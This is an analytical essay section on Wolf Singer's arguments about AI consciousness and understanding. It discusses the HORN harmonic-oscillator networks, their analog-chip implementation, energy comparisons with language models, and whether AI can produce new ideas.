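The answer is partly convincing, but "explicit" poorly describes what a language model acquires. Singer calls a prior implicit when it shapes perception without the perceiver's knowledge. What a model learns in training is stored in the strengths of its connections, and the model generally cannot trace an answer to the texts behind it. In that respect, its grasp of fairness is at least as implicit as a person's.

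The argument therefore depends mainly on bonding, but Singer never explains why bonding is necessary. The best clue is in the Berlin lecture, where he describes how a child discovers that it is a self through years of exchange with particular people. A conversation with a chatbot normally doesn't change the network's connections, so nothing comparable builds up. This difference is real, but it comes from how engineers currently train and use these systems, which they could change. The route through a machine culture also suggests that bonds with humans may be unnecessary.

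### Two ways of assessing language models

In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, the neuroscientists Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) argued against consciousness in language models soon after chatbots had become popular. Aru had also run the face experiment with Singer. The paper is about plain experience, which Singer's cultural argument does not settle.

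Aru and colleagues argued that a model receives only strings of text, which are meagre compared with what reaches an animal's senses. This objection has lost the most force, since later models also take in images and sound. Aru and colleagues anticipated this and replied that more data would not help without a subject for whom the data matter. A person in a flotation tank receives almost no sensory input but stays conscious.

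Their architectural argument is closer to Singer's. In mammals, consciousness seems to depend on dense loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and language models have nothing similar. In one theory that Aru and Larkum helped to develop, consciousness requires certain large cortical neurons to combine signals from the senses with signals from elsewhere in the cortex, and anaesthetics disrupt this process. The theory is specific enough to test, but generalising from mammals is risky. Singer points out that birds lack the six-layered mammalian cortex but have abundant recurrent connections in the areas that probably support conscious processing. If crows are conscious, recurrence is a better candidate for a general requirement than the mammalian layout. Aru and colleagues describe Singer's synchrony theory as "less influential today".

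Finally, they suggested that consciousness may be inseparable from the organisation of living things, which must constantly maintain themselves or die, but they did not claim that software could never be conscious. They concluded that current models only mimic signs of consciousness embedded in human language.

That is a good reason to distrust a chatbot that describes its inner life. But it is awkward for Singer, because on his theory people also learn from others to describe themselves as having an immaterial self. The difference between the person and the chatbot would have to be the underlying awareness, and to account for that he has to appeal to the dynamics of the brain.

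Functionalists, by contrast, hold that consciousness depends on what a system does with information, whatever the system is made of. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took this as a working assumption and drew up fourteen indicators from neuroscientific theories of consciousness. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, they found no existing system with more than a few of these indicators, but argued that engineers could probably build most of them with current techniques.

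Chandaria and colleagues drop the assumption that computation is the right level for assessing consciousness. They distinguish five levels: behaviour, computation, the physical pattern of cause and effect, the living organism, and the organism in its environment. An assessor decides how likely each level is to be the one that matters, judges how well a system does at each, and takes a weighted average. In an invented example, an assessor gives a language model a 50 percent chance of being conscious if computation is what matters and a 1 percent chance if one of the deeper levels is. With 60 percent of the weight on computation, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 30 percent. With only 10 percent on computation, the same judgements of the evidence give about 6 percent.

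In the report's illustrations, the figure for current language models runs from below 1 percent to roughly 80 percent. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this range shows how much depends on the assumptions and is not a measurement. One of them, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, questions in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* whether computation is sufficient for consciousness, and gives reasons to doubt that AI is or could be conscious.

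Singer's two arguments would enter such a calculation at different levels. His argument about brain states belongs at the level of computation if only the processing matters, and at the level of physical cause and effect if the physical rhythms themselves matter. His social argument is closest to the level of the organism in its environment. It should not count there as evidence against all machine experience, because the animals he considers conscious would fail the same test.

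## Large language models, energy and a network that computes with waves, 2022 to 2026

Singer's clearest published comments on large language models fill only a few paragraphs of *Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks* (Singer and Effenberger, 2025), an article he wrote with his colleague Felix Effenberger. The two write that these models "seemingly pass the Turing test", in which a judge tries to tell a machine's written conversation from a person's. They add that machines now excel at tasks people thought required reasoning, judgement and "understanding of meaning", and that people experience this as an attack on their dignity. They don't dispute the performance, but they question whether the brain is well modelled by such machines, which they say differ from it in at least four ways. The cortex has far more recurrent connections, uses timing to compute, stores and processes information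 in the same place, and works largely with continuous (analog) quantities instead of digital ones.

The article also covers the transformer, which Singer had left out of his 2021 chapter. Singer and Effenberger grant that the transformer captures some aspects of recurrent dynamics but still class it as a feed-forward network. According to the article, Singer contributed the neurobiology and Effenberger the computing, so this part may be more Effenberger's view than Singer's.

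They are right about how a model produces a single word. But when a chatbot writes an answer, it adds each new word to the text from which it computes the next one. The whole system therefore has a loop, though it runs through the text and not through connections between units. Models that work through a problem in writing before they answer depend heavily on this loop. Singer could fairly reply that it is a poor substitute for cortical feedback, in which large numbers of neurons constantly influence one another.

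Most available accounts of Singer's public appearances in 2025 come from the organisers. On 5 May, SPRIND, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation, released a podcast with Singer and Effenberger, which the Ernst Strüngmann Institute (ESI) advertised as offering "a completely new direction for artificial intelligence". Singer lectured in Weimar on 27 May. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's announcement put "understand" in quotation marks when describing what language models do, and stated that artificial systems work serially and "are not dynamic". The description of them as serial is too simple, since Singer and Effenberger themselves attribute much of the recent progress to chips that compute in parallel. ESI's media list for Singer also includes an item from the science site Spektrum.de, dated 9 July, with the same title as the Weimar announcement. The newest entry, from later that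 month, is about optical illusions.

### A network of swings

Singer's main new evidence from these years is a simulation. Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, with Singer as senior author, built recurrent networks in which every unit is a damped harmonic oscillator. Such a unit behaves like a playground swing, which moves back and forth after a push and slowly comes to rest. The team named the design HORN, for harmonic oscillator recurrent network. A unit usually represents a small circuit of cortical neurons, not a single cell. It obeys the equation

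x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = F.

Here x is the swing's displacement, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The term ω²x is the pull back towards the middle, and a larger ω makes the swing move back and forth faster. The term 2γx′ is friction. F is the push, which combines the outside signal with signals from the other units.

The computer calculates this in small steps. At each step it adds the push to the velocity, subtracts 2γ times the old velocity and ω² times the displacement, and then adds the new velocity to the displacement. Suppose ω is 0.224, γ is 0.01, and one push gives a resting unit a velocity of 1. Its displacement is then 1, 1.93 and 2.74 over the first three steps. It peaks after about seven steps and completes a full swing after about 28, by which time the amplitude has fallen by a quarter.

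If γ is larger than ω, friction makes the unit return slowly to rest without swinging. The team could therefore switch off the oscillations by changing a single number and leaving the connections alone, which nobody can do in a living brain. Performance dropped when the oscillations were switched off.

The main task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The network received the brightness of one pixel at a time, row by row, and had to identify the digit after all 784. A vertical stroke produces a bright pixel at the same place in each row, so it pushes the units once every 28 steps. If a unit takes 28 steps to swing, each push comes at the same point in its cycle and the pushes build up. This resonance lets the unit detect the stroke before any training. The researchers searched for the best value of ω, so some of the network's skill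 came from matching it to the task. They also tested spoken digits, the prediction of an irregular time series, and a harder version of the MNIST task in which scrambling the pixel order destroys this rhythm.

Effenberger and colleagues compared HORNs with simple recurrent networks, with "leaky integrators" (units whose activity just decays), and with the LSTM and a similar design, the GRU. They gave each network about the same number of adjustable values. With roughly 2,500 of these, a HORN had 43 units, a GRU 25 and an LSTM 22. With roughly 10,000, a HORN had 94 units, a GRU 54 and an LSTM 47. The team trained ten copies of each network from different random starting points, for up to 100 passes through the data.

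The HORNs learned faster and generally performed better, especially among the smallest networks. They were also less affected by noise. When the researchers added random variation to the pixels, the HORNs' accuracy fell only gradually, even if the test noise differed from the training noise. An oscillator responds weakly to changes much faster than its own rhythm, so it filters out much of the random flicker.

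In another experiment, 196 oscillators received the whole image at once for a single step and then interacted for 150 steps, as waves of activity travelled across the network. The best accuracy was 90.21 percent. Ordinary image-recognition networks passed 99 percent on these digits in the 1990s, so although a HORN is an efficient small recurrent network, it does not match the best digital systems.

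### What the oscillators add to the case

The simulation makes it more plausible that cortical rhythms are useful. Performance on the scrambled digits improved when the team gave the units different natural frequencies or put varying delays on their connections, without adding adjustable values. This partly answers critics who considered the brain's rhythms too irregular to be useful, but each simulated unit keeps its natural frequency, and Effenberger and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture the frequency changes seen in real neurons.

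Rhythm also doesn't explain all the improvement, because leaky integrators sometimes did well too once the researchers had tuned them. The team attributes this to both designs adding to the previous state at each step instead of replacing it, which makes training more stable.

The results are much weaker evidence about binding. In the Ernst Strüngmann Institute's press release on the study, *Researchers discover novel computational principle based on oscillatory brain dynamics* (2025), Singer describes the work as "confirming the hypothesis" that synchronised oscillations can bind features. But the digit tasks never showed the network two objects at once whose features it could have mixed up. A fair test would show it something like the red square and the green circle together. As the uniform HORNs learned, synchrony across the whole network fell and gave way to finer patterns that differed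 from digit to digit. Those patterns helped the network tell digits apart, which is a different task from working out which parts belong to which object.

The researchers trained the networks on digital computers with backpropagation through time. Singer regards this method as biologically implausible, so the team also tested whether a local rule could replace it for the recurrent connections, while the input and output connections still learned by backpropagation. In uniform networks, the rule that nearly matched backpropagation was the reverse of Hebb's and weakened connections between units that were active together. In networks with mixed frequencies, the ordinary Hebbian rule did better than leaving the recurrent connections fixed. Singer and Effenberger blur this distinction in their article by crediting a "Hebbian rule" with the result in uniform networks.

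Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Frequency-Based Reservoir computing* (2026) cites the HORN's advantage in pattern recognition and presents a network built from a different kind of oscillating unit. Noise was critical for accurate prediction in that network, but connections between the units were optional. This suggests that an oscillating network can do some useful computing without the interference between units that Singer emphasises.

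### Understanding as many relations at once

In the Max Planck Society's *The brain calculates with waves*, another version of the press release, Singer also says that waves suit tasks in which a brain must evaluate many "nested relations" at once. Such tasks, he says, "need to be solved to comprehend visual scenes and language".

The sentence "The keys that the man who called left are gone" shows what he means. The man called, the man left the keys, and the keys are gone. A reader has to fit each of these relations inside the next, even though the words that belong together are far apart.

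None of the HORN's benchmarks tested this. A network that recognises spoken digits must tell ten words apart, but it doesn't need to work out how one word relates to another. The researchers also did not compare HORNs with a transformer. Their results are therefore not evidence that oscillators understand language better than language models do.

A transformer relates the words of a text to one another again in each layer, so a relation found in one layer can become part of a larger relation in the next, which is roughly what nesting requires. Effenberger and colleagues write that analyzing spoken language is "notoriously difficult" for digital computers that rely on serial feed-forward processing. This was a fair description for decades, but it is hard to reconcile with Singer and Effenberger's own remark that machines now excel at tasks thought to require understanding meaning. If understanding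 language consists of evaluating nested relations, language models already understand a good deal of it.

Singer could insist that the relations must be evaluated simultaneously, as interfering waves would. But a student who works out a Latin sentence clause by clause understands it in the end. Simultaneous evaluation may explain why the brain is so fast, but it does not seem necessary for understanding. Singer could also point out that he was speaking of "stimulus features", and argue that understanding has to start from the senses. That argument would count against a system that had received only text, but it would not favour the HORN, whose main input was a string of brightness values.

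### Energy and analog chips

Singer's case is stronger on hardware and energy use. He and Effenberger argue that digital systems handle relations by "brute force", adding ever more hardware, and that analog chips using oscillators could do the same work with far less energy.

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. In August 2025 Google estimated that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, as much energy as a brain uses in about 43 seconds. In ten minutes of thinking about a question, a brain uses about 3.3 watt-hours, nearly fourteen times as much as the prompt.

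This comparison favors the machine, because Google's figure leaves out the energy used to train the model, and an AI agent that works for hours uses far more than a median prompt. The figure for the brain also leaves out energy, such as that used by the rest of the body and during the years of growing up. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Training a leading language model takes vastly more, but millions of people then share the result. Which of the two is more efficient depends on the task and on how one allocates all this energy.

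Efficiency and understanding are separate matters. If the same language model ran on a tenth of the electricity, it would give the same answers and understand as much or as little as before.

The analog chips are at an early stage. In *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network*, Carvalho, Ulmann and colleagues (2025), again including Singer, built a HORN on an analog computer, in which voltages rise and fall as the oscillators would. The machine had room for only four oscillators and required a simpler design, for example one without inhibitory connections. The team first trained a digital version, which classified 59.24 percent of the handwritten digits correctly, and then transferred its connections to the analog machine.

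The voltages followed the simulation well in most cases. But when the team applied the digital version's final classification step to them, the results matched the digital version's for only 28.39 percent of the digits. The digital classifier relied on differences too fine for the analog hardware, which is accurate to about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team then trained a new classifier on the analog recordings, which reached 75.50 percent, compared with 73.75 percent for the same kind of classifier on the digital network's activity. The oscillators had thus preserved the information, but much of the final performance depended on how the team read it out.

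Carvalho and colleagues describe the approach as extremely power-efficient, but their experiment tested accuracy, not energy use. It could hardly have saved any energy, because each digit took six seconds and the team first simulated the network's response to it on a digital computer to set the strength of the input. A larger chip that learned and classified by itself would be a much better test. Singer and Effenberger have a commercial interest in the outcome, since they have applied for a European patent on hardware of this kind.

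Singer and Effenberger also compare their oscillators with quantum computers. In both, waves can overlap and interfere, so a single process can combine many pieces of information, but the oscillators have the advantage of working at room temperature. They concede that a HORN cannot reproduce entanglement, in which the state of several particles cannot be fully described by describing each one separately. This concession is important because entanglement is the reason that describing 50 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, can take 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about a quadrillion. Describing 50 oscillators at one moment takes only 100 numbers, a displacement and a velocity for each. Interference alone, which also occurs in ripples on a pond, does not produce this complexity. The analogy may help people picture the computation, but it gives no reason to expect the speed-ups of a quantum computer.

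### The housefly and the new idea

DAI Heidelberg's *Wolf Singer and Hannah Monyer* advertises a public conversation between Singer and the neuroscientist Hannah Monyer. It quotes him as saying "A housefly outshines any robot!", the boldest claim linked to his name. It adds that artificial intelligences lack essential characteristics of natural neuronal networks and so "lack the ability to develop new ideas". The organisers worded that second statement, but they present it as his view.

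The announcement is undated, but DAI Heidelberg had used nearly the same text, without the housefly, for an event that it postponed because of the pandemic. The claim about new ideas therefore probably predates ChatGPT, and the organisers kept it when they advertised the conversation again. In its description of the 2025 podcast, SPRIND also mentioned the housefly, promising to explain why it is more intelligent than we think.

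The remark is reasonable when applied to robots. A fly can cross a cluttered room, land upside down on the ceiling and dodge a hand, with a tiny brain that needs hardly any energy. But these skills involve moving and sensing. A fly cannot follow an argument, so its superiority over robots does not show what a language model can do with ideas.

The claim that AI cannot have new ideas is much harder to defend. Even if AI lacks important features of the brain, the claim follows only if those features are the only way to get new ideas. A single good counterexample would refute it. AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner sequences were already a candidate, though a sceptic could say that Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

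A better one came from mathematics in May 2025, when Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise computer programs and an automatic test selects the best versions. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve runs on ordinary digital chips and has no oscillating units. The language models proposed the changes, and the engineers had not supplied the method, though a sceptic could credit the repeated testing.

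Researchers in Singer's organisation have reached a similar view. According to a study reported in Max Planck Neuroscience's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution?* (2026), AI systems can find strategies outside typical human patterns of thinking and searching. The study also examines when such a discovery lastingly expands human knowledge, which is a separate question from whether the machine had the idea.

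A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. AlphaEvolve depends on a test that a computer can run, so it can discard its failures, and no equally definite test exists for whether a research question is worth pursuing. Singer could reasonably doubt that this kind of success carries over to open-ended work. But according to the announcement, AI lacks the ability altogether, and one new method of multiplication is enough to show that this claim is too strong.
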